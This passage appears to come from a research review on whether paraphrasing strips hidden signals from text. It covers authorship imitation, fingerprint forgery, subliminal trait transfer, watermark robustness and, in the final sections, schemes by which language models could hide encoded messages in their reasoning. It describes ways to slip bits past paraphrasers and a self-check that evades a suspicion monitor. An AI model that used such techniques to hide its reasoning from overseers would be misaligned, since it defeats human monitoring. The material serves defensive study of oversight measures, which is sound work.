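Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejection was 69% higher for imitations. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's versions had a more varied vocabulary, which is a likely reason, since the phrases people repeat help to identify them. The neural methods may partly have been detecting machine writing, in which case the imitations would fail no matter whom GPT-4o was imitating.

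Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, showed each model three reviews by one person, and asked it to write a new review of a different kind of product. They used LUAR to measure the distance between the new review and the person's own writing, and counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below the threshold that best separated same-author from different-author pairs.

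Gemini 3 Pro passed this test 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. But Gemini had copied much of the writing it was supposed to imitate. Under each of two prompts, its reviews contained about 700 exact sentence matches with the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. It copied heavily even when instructed not to. A copied sentence keeps all its author's marks, so Gemini's success is weak evidence about whether a model can reproduce a style in new sentences.

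More strategic attacks may do better than simple prompting. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues, whose attacks on verification systems succeeded in up to 78% of attempts to impersonate an author and up to 92% of attempts to hide one. Verification systems can therefore be vulnerable even when simple prompting fails to defeat them.

Newer models can also imitate people from memory. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a subreddit, and asked it to write two comments in that person's style. When shown its own imitations, Opus named the target from at least one of them for 88 of 565 accounts. Nearly all the successes came from users already familiar to the model. Among users it had both rated as familiar and identified from their real comments, it succeeded for 45%. Opus was both imitator and judge, so an independent verification method might reject many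 of these comments. Some may also have matched the target's favourite subject more than their style.

None of these experiments shows whether the original author stays recognisable. When a method concludes that the target author did not write GPT-4o's rewrite, the text could still resemble the source author's writing, or it could mainly resemble GPT-4o's. The failed imitations do show that a model cannot easily replace one person's habits of grammar and repetition with another's, even if it can disrupt them.

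### Whether content counts as a hidden signal

The most durable cues in the ranking are also the easiest to see. A reviewer who cites their own paper reveals who they are, and a paraphraser is supposed to preserve the citation. *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes research in which language models inferred from a few comments where people lived, what they did and what interested them, and then searched for them on the web. This requires no analysis of style, so the only reliable defence is to leave such facts out.

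However, readers can see a fact without recognizing what it reveals. Most people who read the review about growth and happiness would see only an opinion on economics, but a specialist might recognize a colleague. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap also depends on what different readers can learn from the same text, and by that standard the reviewer's identity is hidden from most readers. The comparison is inexact because nobody chose the reviewer's opinions as a code, and an outsider could learn to interpret them by reading the reviewer's published work.

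Whether to count content therefore depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to stay anonymous should count every cue, because either a comma or an opinion could give them away. A test of how well paraphrasing removes signals in the wording should exclude cues in the content, which a faithful paraphraser keeps. Suppose a reader correctly names 40 authors out of 100, 20 from content alone and 20 from wording alone. If a paraphraser removed every cue in the wording, the reader could still name the 20 authors identified from content, so the surviving share would be 50%.

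By this reasoning, the shares of 62% to 90% for Opus on Reddit comments, public reviews, stories and papers are upper limits rather than estimates of how much of the wording signal it could still use, provided that its success with content did not decline. Masking the content words, as Zeng and Nini did, isolates the wording better but cannot fully separate it from content. For example, if a reviewer begins every criticism with "perhaps", the habit survives the masking of nouns and verbs, and it may reflect either writing style or real doubt.

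## Which marks of a language model survive rewriting

When developers paraphrase a reasoning trace, one language model rewrites text that another wrote. Most of the experiments so far began with human writing, but researchers have also rewritten AI models' answers to see whether they keep the model's fingerprint, the writing habits that let a reader tell which language model produced a text. These experiments are closer to the reasoning case, and they can give the attributor more training text than it usually has from a person. Zhai and colleagues had 80 training posts from each blogger, while a researcher can ask a chatbot for 10,000 answers and put them all through the rewriter. However, a fingerprint is an accidental habit, like Hamilton's "upon", and carries no message.

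### Two studies that appear to disagree

For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They fine-tuned a neural classifier on 10,000 answers per chatbot and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o mini then rewrote the answers. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on translations into Chinese and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries.

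Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, found much larger losses. Seven models wrote passages about financial risk, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. A classifier that counts words and word pairs identified the source of 98.7% of the original passages and 96.7% of those put through round-trip translation. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing, to 46.9% when the rewriter tried to evade stylometry, and to 29.0% after style transfer, which here meant imitating the risk sections of company filings.

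| Texts | Rewriting | Classifier trained on | Accuracy | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots | Paraphrase | Paraphrases | 91.4% | 93% |
| Five chatbots | Translation into Chinese | Translations | 91.8% | 93% |
| Five chatbots | Summary | Summaries | 58.1% | 49% |
| Seven models | Round-trip translation | Originals | 96.7% | 98% |
| Seven models | Paraphrase | Originals | 53.1% | 46% |
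| Seven models | Evasion | Originals | 46.9% | 39% |
| Seven models | Style transfer | Originals | 29.0% | 17% |

The studies may disagree about paraphrasing because Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, while Armstrong's main classifier was trained only on originals (third column).

Armstrong also tested this explanation. A classifier that counts character sequences scored 51.0% on paraphrases when trained only on originals, and 99.8% when its training data included examples of all four kinds of rewriting. Its score on style transfer rose from 49.0% to 99.3%. Retraining alone can therefore explain the whole gap between the two studies. By the Fano bound, the classifier's guesses on the style-transfer passages carried at least 0.49 bits about the source before retraining and at least 2.73 bits after it, out of a possible 2.81.

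The classifier also worked on kinds of rewriting that were missing from its training data. When Armstrong left out paraphrases but kept the other three kinds, accuracy on paraphrases was still 99.8%. Leaving out style transfer instead lowered accuracy on it to 83.4%.

Accuracy so close to 100% may be inflated. If the original of a passage was in the training data and its paraphrase in the test data, the classifier could have matched them by subject, and Armstrong does not describe how the passages were divided. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, prevented this by keeping every version of every answer to a prompt together, in either the training data or the test data. They used eight models, 799 prompts and a simple classifier, and they recomputed its features for each version of the text, which implies that they retrained it too. Accuracy fell from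 81.4% to 71.9% after GPT-4o mini paraphrased the full answers. Guessing would score 12.5%, so 86% of the accuracy above chance survived.

That estimate is probably safer than Armstrong's, and it is close to the 73% and 89% in Utpala and colleagues' adaptive tests on human reviews.

A fixed attributor can be confidently wrong about rewritten text. Armstrong allowed one classifier to abstain when it could not narrow the source to a single candidate. The classifier abstained on nearly all paraphrases and named a single wrong source in only 0.3% of cases, but after style transfer it named a single wrong source in 41%.

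### Words, layout and content

To find which features identify a chatbot, Sun and colleagues removed or scrambled parts of the text and retrained the classifier on the result. Without punctuation and formatting, accuracy was 95.1%. Shuffling the words as well lowered it only to 88.9%, so word order matters little. Shuffling the letters lowered it to 39.1%. The chatbots differ in their favourite phrases, such as ChatGPT's "certainly" and Claude's "according to the text", and in how often they use very common words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the others.

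Layout is nearly as revealing. When Sun and colleagues replaced the prose with "xxx" and kept only headings, lists, bold type and similar elements, the classifier was right 73.1% of the time. Shuffled words alone preserve 89% of the original accuracy above chance, and layout alone preserves 69%. These shares add up to more than 100% because either the words or the layout is often enough to identify the chatbot, so a rewriter that damages only one will barely lower the accuracy.

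A paraphraser can change many words and still leave the layout, the length and much of the vocabulary in place. The results on paraphrases and translations are therefore not enough to support Sun and colleagues' inference that meaning identifies a model better than its exact choice of words. Modarres and colleagues tested these features separately by paraphrasing the answers, cleaning them, or doing both. Cleaning removed formatting, capitals, punctuation, and the first and last 15 words of longer answers. The table shows the surviving share for each type of feature.

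| Features | Accuracy on originals | Paraphrased | Cleaned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, length and punctuation | 52.4% | 89% | 33% | 27% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 85% | 77% | 61% |
| Words and character sequences | 80.1% | 82% | 82% | 61% |
| Text embedding | 66.0% | 85% | 72% | 55% |
| All of these | 81.4% | 86% | 79% | 63% |

Layout survived paraphrasing better than anything else, though spelling and punctuation are usually the first human marks to disappear. This is probably because the paraphraser was instructed to keep the arrangement of paragraphs and lists. A few lines of ordinary code then removed two thirds of the layout signal without changing the meaning. Paraphrasing alone and cleaning alone each left about 80% of the signal in the words, and together they left 61%. Anyone relying on a paraphraser to remove hidden signals should therefore clean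 the formatting too.

Some of the remaining signal is in the content of the models' answers. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on answers in English and tested them on answers that the same models had written in Chinese. Accuracy was 16.8%, barely above chance, with grammar and vocabulary statistics, and 40.2% with embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning. Not all of that 40.2% comes from content, because embeddings also reflect length and style, and the layout features alone reached 35.0%.

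Further evidence comes from comparing types of task. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts identified the model behind 95.3% of answers that gave advice or argued a case, but only 35.9% of answers that rewrote a supplied passage. A model chooses which points to make when it gives advice, but not when it rewrites a passage. Reasoning traces probably fall between the two, because the problem determines some of the steps and the model chooses the rest.

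### Forging another model's fingerprint

Unlike the rewriters in these studies, Yuan and colleagues' small model had a particular model to imitate, and it made one AI model's summaries pass for another's in 61% of cases. The researchers first compiled instructions for each pair of models. To make a GPT summary resemble a Gemini one, for example, an instruction might be to add words such as "this" and "also", or to split long sentences. A larger model followed the instructions to produce several versions, and the researchers' own classifier picked the one most like the target. They trained the small model on these choices. They then trained it on its own attempts, ranking factual accuracy above resemblance to the target.

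The instructions raised the larger model's success rate on news summaries to 54.1%, from 35.8% with only examples to copy. The small model reached 70.2%, compared with 39.3% for the best earlier method.

Yuan and colleagues compared methods on rewrites that were equally faithful to the source document by an automatic measure, because forgery might be easy if the rewriter could change the content freely. Across four kinds of text, their method still succeeded 60.6% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier method. Claude's fingerprint was the hardest to forge, with an average success rate of 39.7%, but the rate ranged from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news.

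The forgeries also succeeded less often when the classifiers had more labels to choose from. In the main test, the only labels were Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. When Yuan and colleagues added Gemma, an open model from Google, success on news fell from 70.2% to 41.4%. The forging model was a version of Gemma, so the forgeries may have kept some of its marks. But adding Qwen, an unrelated open model, lowered success to 48.0%, so the forgeries may simply have resembled the output of open models in general. Adding a label for human writers made no difference.

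### Models that favour their own answers

All the attributors above are classifiers trained for attribution. For a paraphrased reasoning trace, the reader that matters is the model that wrote the original, so we also need to know what a model recognises in its own text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) studied this through the known tendency of models to prefer their own work when judging it against other models' work.

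Mahbub and Feng had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then judged its own answers against those of the other models. The study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these cases, a judge that identified an answer as its own was more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

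Replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer and to prefer it over another. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so most of the drop was not due to the synonyms making the answer worse.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer. The judge became better at recognizing its own answer and preferred it more often. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with once both are in its own style. A faithful paraphrase can't prevent this, because the two answers pick different options and the paraphrase must keep the rival's choice.

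Style still affected the judges' choices when it conflicted with their opinions. Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct option with an explanation by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with an explanation by the rival. The three stronger models then became more likely to choose the correct option. The result for paraphrases is weaker evidence that a fingerprint survived, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer may have recognised it or may have made the same mistake about the passage twice.

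### Marks that the rewriter adds

A language model that paraphrases a text adds its own habits to whatever remains of the author's. For example, the 35.9% accuracy on rewriting tasks is low compared with the accuracy on advice, but it is almost three times chance, even though all eight models started from the same passages. In Armstrong's experiment, a classifier that separated machine text from human text remained almost perfect after every kind of rewriting. This is not surprising, because the last writer was always a machine. Differences in genre may also have helped, since the human texts were extracts from company filings and the machine texts were summaries.

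Counting words reveals habits like these, but a rewriter can also add a mark that nobody has managed to see in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a "student" copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

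Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether paraphrases can do the same. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or mentioned the animal or related words. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 ways. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases written without the instruction to love an animal.

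| Animal the teacher loved | Increase in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The preference reached the student even through text that contradicted it. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences attacking dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and the equivalent rise for eagles was 12.8 points. A third model rechecked a sample of the paraphrases and rejected only 1% to 2%, and few of those had softened the criticism.

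The signal must therefore be in the wording, or in differences of meaning too slight for the checks to catch. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the paraphrases for faithfulness and that only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. Even so, paraphrasing in their study added a hidden signal to sentences that had contained none, the reverse of its usual role.

### When hidden traits fail to pass on

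Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how the trait travels. Let h(p, x) be a model's internal activity, written as a list of numbers, when it reads a system prompt p followed by a text x. The effect of telling the model to love cats is then roughly a fixed shift:

v = average over x of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

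Adding v to the activity of an ordinary copy of the model makes it favour cats without any instruction. It also changes the copy's output in small ways unrelated to cats. A student that learns to reproduce those changes acquires a shift close to v, so it favours cats too. Blank and colleagues showed this mainly with numbers, but they also used paraphrases to pass a preference for tigers to a Llama model and found that a single vector accounted for much of the effect.

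This explains why some traits fail to transfer. Directly adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make the Qwen model favour that animal, and neither did training it on a teacher's numbers.

The training method matters too. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices, α scales the correction and the rank r limits how complex it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen on number sequences at many ranks. The effect was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Dolphins, the most successful animal in Gisler and colleagues' test, did not transfer at any rank.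 OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.1 nano's results depend on LoRA.

Changing the prompt can also hide the trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

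Researchers disagree about whether this makes subliminal learning a fragile curiosity. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights. But a July 2026 post by Lawrence Feng, cited in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), claims in its title that the effect occurs at every rank given the right learning rate and enough data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in all eight of its new training tasks. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the effect to training in which a student receives only a judge's scores, though in that setting a trait could transfer to one student and not to another.

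A teacher model can usually pass a hidden preference to a student only if both are the same model. Blank and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models represent concepts. In their tests, the vector from one model helped predict that model's own text, but not reliably another's. Gisler and colleagues mention an experiment in which a trait did pass between different models, but the meaning of the training texts still contained hints of the trait. A paraphraser unrelated to the model that trains on its output should therefore be less likely to pass on a hidden preference, though its ordinary habits can still get through. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

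## How small remnants add up over long texts

A signal too weak to detect in a paragraph can be easy to detect in a book, because the odds from independent cues multiply, as they did in Mosteller and Wallace's analysis. A hundred independent cues that each favour the same author by only 1.05 to one give combined odds of about 131 to one. If rewriting weakens the cues in a text without removing them, a reader can make up for the loss by collecting more text.

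This is hard to test on human style because nobody knows how strong an author's signal was to begin with. Text watermarks avoid that problem. A watermark is a statistical pattern that an operator adds to a model's word choices so that a program with a secret key can later recognise the text. The operator sets the pattern's strength, and researchers can measure how much of it survives paraphrasing.

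*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 and that Anthropic announced in August 2026 that all new Claude models would carry a similar watermark. Anthropic says the watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. Outsiders cannot yet check this on Claude, so researchers use open models to measure how well watermarks survive.

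### The green-list watermark

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary. In a green-list watermark, a program uses the secret key and the preceding token to select a share g of the vocabulary, often a quarter, and adds a fixed bonus to the scores of those "green" tokens. The model then picks a token as usual. The bonus makes a green token more likely when several words would fit, but has little effect when only one does. The list changes with the preceding token, so the text looks ordinary to someone without the key.

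A detector with the key reconstructs each list and counts the green tokens. In T tokens of unmarked text, it expects gT of them, with a standard deviation of √(g(1 − g)T). If the observed share is p, the text's score is

z = (p − g)√T / √(g(1 − g))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. About one in 30,000 unmarked texts reaches z = 4. As long as p stays above g by the same amount, z grows with the square root of the text's length.

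An invented example shows what paraphrasing does to the score. Suppose g is 0.25 and 45% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green. After paraphrasing, only 30% are. Solving the formula for length gives

T = z²g(1 − g) / (p − g)²

To reach z = 4, the detector needs 75 tokens of the original but 1,200 tokens of the paraphrase. Paraphrasing cut the excess of green tokens from 20 percentage points to 5, which is 25% of its original size. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the excess, so the signal is still detectable but takes 16 times as much text.

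A 200-token passage of this paraphrase would score about 1.6 on average, and one unmarked passage in 20 scores that high by chance. Six paraphrased passages from the same source contain 1,200 tokens, and their combined score would average 4. About half of such collections would score below 4, and the detector would miss them. Catching 95% of collections would take about 2,500 tokens.

### Why paraphrasing dilutes the mark

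A green token usually stays green if the paraphraser keeps both it and the token before it. If either changes, the token in that position is green only by chance, with probability g. Replaced words therefore pull p towards g but not below it. If a fraction s of the token pairs survives, the new share of green tokens is about g + s(p − g), so in the invented example a quarter of the pairs survived. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) argues similarly that, for a watermark that carries a longer message, mild paraphrasing dilutes the signal but the signal-to-noise ratio still grows with the length of the text.

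In an encouraging early study, *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) could detect a different kind of watermark from 35 tokens after randomly changing 40% to 50% of them. But watermarks withstand random changes more easily than paraphrasing, and with a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers could detect the watermark in only about a quarter of the responses, which were typically around 100 tokens long.

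Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested the green-list watermark against paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 and a specialised paraphrasing model. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one (50% is chance). AUC stayed above 85% with 200 tokens and above 90% with 600. They also paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers, with prizes for those who best removed the watermark while keeping the meaning. The students were better at removing it than the models, but the detector still identified their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a threshold that would flag one unmarked text in 100,000.

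### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests are less favourable, especially on short texts. *AliMark* (2026) uses 12-sentence passages, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) tests three watermarks on single responses. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026) uses 1,500-token passages, paraphrased up to eight times. The table gives the share of paraphrased texts that each detector caught when set to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts.

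| Test | Text | Detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AliMark*, green list | 12 sentences | 0–0.2% | 56–63% |
| *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, three watermarks | One response | 2.2–8.5% | 52–75% |
| Mansouri and colleagues, z-score, one paraphrase | 1,500 tokens | 42% | 74% |
| Mansouri and colleagues, z-score, eight paraphrases | 1,500 tokens | 24% | 67% |
| Mansouri and colleagues, new detector, one paraphrase | 1,500 tokens | 84% | 96% |
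| Mansouri and colleagues, new detector, eight paraphrases | 1,500 tokens | 64% | 91% |

Detection was better on the longer texts, but the tests also differed in their models, watermarks and paraphrasers. Mansouri and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by cutting their passages to 1,000, 500 and 300 tokens, and every method did worse. Detection also depended heavily on the paraphraser. With Gemma instead of Mistral, the AUC of the ordinary z-score after one paraphrase was only 56.5%, even with 1,500 tokens.

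The single responses keep a remnant of the watermark, but it is too weak to detect reliably in one text. If the scores follow a normal curve, an AUC of 70% means that marked texts score on average about 0.74 standard deviations higher than unmarked ones. At a 1% false alarm rate, a detector would then catch about 6% of single marked responses, close to what the researchers measured. Averaging the scores of 16 independent responses would widen the gap to about three standard deviations, and the detector would catch roughly three quarters of such sets. The result for 16 responses is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that every response carries the same watermark and keeps a similar remnant.

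A text that drops below a watermark detection threshold after paraphrasing can still contain some of the mark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing erased the mark from every text in which two types of watermark had been detectable, and from 58 of 59 texts with SynthID, Google's method. That is a serious failure for a court examining one document. But the marks were already hard to detect before paraphrasing. The detector had found SynthID in only 20% of the original texts, so a small loss could have been enough to hide it.

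Other watermark designs survive paraphrasing better. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports a watermark for models made of many specialised parts. After paraphrasing, the detector still found the watermark in 34.9% of one model's texts and 57.0% of another's, while flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had no watermark.

### Better readers need less text

The new detector in the table uses the same green and red tokens as the z-score. The z-score is an average over the whole text, but a paraphraser may rewrite one sentence heavily and barely touch the next. Mansouri and colleagues therefore score overlapping windows of about 50 tokens and look for places where green tokens cluster. They also paraphrase the text again and check how much each window's score changes. After one paraphrase, a classifier trained on these measurements caught twice as many texts as the z-score did. The comparison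 texts were all human writing or paraphrases of it, so the classifier may have learned some differences unrelated to the watermark.

Mansouri and colleagues also tried a paraphraser that other researchers had trained to lower the z-score. It reduced the z-score's AUC to 52%, almost to the level of guessing, while the new detector's AUC was 83%. Nobody had trained the paraphraser against the new detector, and doing so might lower that detector's AUC too. Mutant-X similarly worked mostly against the attributor that had guided it.

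The amount of signal per token also depends on how much choice the model has. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) contrast the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about a Californian trail, which leaves far more room for a watermark. On the 20% of their prompts that left the model the least choice, watermark detection was 75% accurate. Adding the score of an ordinary AI-text classifier raised accuracy to over 95%, so weak evidence of different kinds can also add up. Nemecek and colleagues found that detection of SynthID's watermark in computer code was close to chance, and calculations in a reasoning trace may also carry little of such a signal.

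### Sixteen rewritten posts

Pooling texts makes a person's style easier to recognise, much as it makes a watermark easier to detect. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer tested this in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (August 2026), using posts from 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship. They assembled two sets of up to 16 posts for each user, and a program rewrote every post. The attributor LUAR then compared one set with the other sets and ranked the 250 users as possible authors. The table shows how often the true author ranked in the top eight, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance.

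| Rewriting | 1 post | 8 posts | 16 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 100% | 100% |
| RUPTA, a language-model anonymiser | 8.4% | 93.6% | 98.0% |
| KiP | 17.6% | 86.4% | 97.8% |
| JAMDEC | 8.4% | 41.6% | 74.8% |
| New program, posts chosen separately | 14.5% | 53.3% | 75.1% |
| New program, posts chosen jointly | 3.6% | 31.8% | 60.7% |

JAMDEC looks very effective on single posts, where the surviving share is 12%, but with 16 posts the share rises to 74%. Part of this increase is because accuracy on the originals cannot exceed 100%, but the absolute figures rise clearly too. Someone who tested JAMDEC on one post at a time would greatly overestimate how well it protects an account with a long history.

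The remedy in the last row is to choose the rewrites together. The new program first summarises each post, and a language model writes four versions from the summary. The program discards the two versions closest in style to the original. It then tries each remaining version in its set and calculates

L = 0.6 × (similarity to the same user's other set) − 0.4 × (similarity to other users' sets)

The program favours versions with a low L, which make one user's two sets look less like each other and more like other people's. For example, if the rewritten posts in one set are full of dashes, the program can choose versions without dashes for the other. This partly cancels out a habit that would otherwise have accumulated over 16 posts. Choosing the versions jointly lowered the attributor's success from 75.1% to 60.7%, with almost no change in the scores for meaning and grammar. On a second collection,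 made up of blog posts, it lowered success from 73.2% to 61.4%.

These gains may be smaller in practice. The program used LUAR to choose the versions, and the test also used LUAR to evaluate the result. A separate attributor based on character and word sequences identified who wrote the posts less often when the new program had rewritten them than when KiP or JAMDEC had, which suggests that the protection was not specific to LUAR. But the program also had advance information about which two sets the test would compare. An investigator who divided the same 32 posts differently might find the halves easier to match.

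Some of the accumulated signal is probably content. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that topics, events and preferences can remain in the rewritten posts, and someone who mentions the same illness in several posts becomes easier to identify with each mention. In one version of the test, they masked links, numbers, emoji and similar details before rewriting. The attributor's success with 16 posts fell from 63.7% to 13.5%, but the score for preserved meaning also fell, from 72.6 to 50.6.

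### When remnants do not add up

More text helps only if the remnants are consistently in the same direction. Suppose a paraphraser left the share of green tokens five percentage points above chance in half of a text's passages and five below in the other half. The average would equal chance, and z would stay near zero however long the text was. The same happens if someone pools texts marked with different keys. A paraphraser's own habits also accumulate, but they appear in everyone's rewritten texts, so they help identify the paraphraser rather than the author.

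Small errors in the detector's expected rate of green tokens add up too. If unmarked text contained 26% green tokens where the detector expected 25%, its z-score would reach 4 after about 30,000 tokens. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* guarded against this by setting its thresholds on unmarked texts that had gone through the same paraphraser. Anyone pooling thousands of reasoning traces would need a similar comparison.

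A model reasoning in code also needs particular information at a particular step, whereas a watermark detector can use a whole text to answer one yes-or-no question. In the invented example, if the model had to read the paraphrased signal after only 100 tokens, the expected score would be 1.15. The model could benefit without the near certainty of z = 4, but its best guess at a single yes-or-no answer would be right only about 70% of the time. If ten steps each depended on such a guess, all ten would be right about 3% of the time. Repeating the message would make it more reliable but would require more text before each step.

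Training can accumulate a weak signal across many texts. Gisler and colleagues' student model acquired its preference for dolphins from 10,000 paraphrases, so a remnant too weak to guide the reasoning in one trace might still influence a model trained on thousands of traces.

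## How much hidden information a paraphraser removes from AI text

Watermarks and fingerprints identify where a text came from, but a model reasoning in a secret code would need to pass itself a message. To measure how well such a message survives, researchers can plant one in AI text, paraphrase the text and have a reader who knows the code try to recover it. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, found that under the right conditions paraphrasing left at most 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text. In 2026 Anwar and colleagues planted a single bit in summaries of loan applications, and some of their codes survived paraphrasing intact.

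### Counting the bits that get through

The models of 2023 showed no sign of using encoded reasoning, so Roger and Greenblatt studied it indirectly, by writing programs that hide messages and can call language models without limit. If these programs hide information at least as well as a model could, the amount that survives paraphrasing is an upper limit on how much a model could keep hidden.

In each test, a program answers a question and uses an encoding scheme to hide a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder with access to the scheme tries to recover the bits. GPT-4 compares the answers with reference answers to check their quality, because training would remove a scheme that made a model's answers worse, and a paraphraser that made them worse would be of little use. Roger and Greenblatt tried six schemes, two of them adapted from watermarks,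 on 256 general requests and 254 maths problems.

If a message is n bits long and a share f of the messages arrive complete, their estimate of the hidden information per answer is

C = n − h(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1)

This is the Fano formula again, with 2ⁿ possible messages in place of N possible authors. For example, if 8% of 30-bit messages arrive complete, C is 2 bits per answer. This is an average over very uneven results, since about one answer in twelve delivers all 30 bits and the rest deliver nothing.

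The formula also counts near misses, messages with only a few wrong bits, as total failures. If each of the 30 bits independently had a 90% chance of surviving, only 4% of messages would arrive complete. The formula would then give about 1 bit per answer, although the answers would carry about 16. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their method underestimates capacity. They also tried two other estimates, one of which treats every bit separately, and the choice made little difference, so near misses on this scale were probably rare.

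### The result and its conditions

Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits. The answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 bytes, depending on the model and the type of question. At those lengths, 2 bits per answer is 1.5 to 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which gives the headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. The only schemes that got more than 1 bit through the paraphraser were those that damaged the answers most.

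How much hidden information a paraphraser removes depends on what it is given. An ordinary paraphraser receives only the answer and is meant to keep everything in it. A context-aware paraphraser also receives the question, with instructions to keep only information relevant to that question, so it can drop material that serves only to carry a hidden message.

Users must also be able to trust the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt mostly used GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's text, reasoning that a model too weak to read a code cannot deliberately pass it on. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that a weak paraphraser may miss important points in the text, while a strong one, such as a copy of the model under suspicion, might collude with that model. Even a paraphraser that does not collude can add a hidden trait of its own, as the dolphin-loving model of Gisler and colleagues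 did.

A paraphraser that notices hidden messages as often as the reader does can still let some through, so someone must also penalise answers that look abnormal. Roger and Greenblatt give a short formula for how much survives. Suppose the reader and the paraphraser each notice a hidden n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the reader notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so on average about nq(1 − q) bits survive. With 30-bit messages, that is 7.5 bits per answer when q = 0.5, and still 2.7 bits when q = 0.9.

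To close this gap, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 score each answer for suspicious content and penalised the high scorers. This ruled out the most blatant scheme. But when they added a self-check to the same scheme that replaced suspicious answers with innocent ones, it still got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspiciousness and only a small loss of quality. The scheme used 30-bit messages, so their formula implies that the whole message survived paraphrasing in about one answer in twelve.

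### Why the paraphraser moves last

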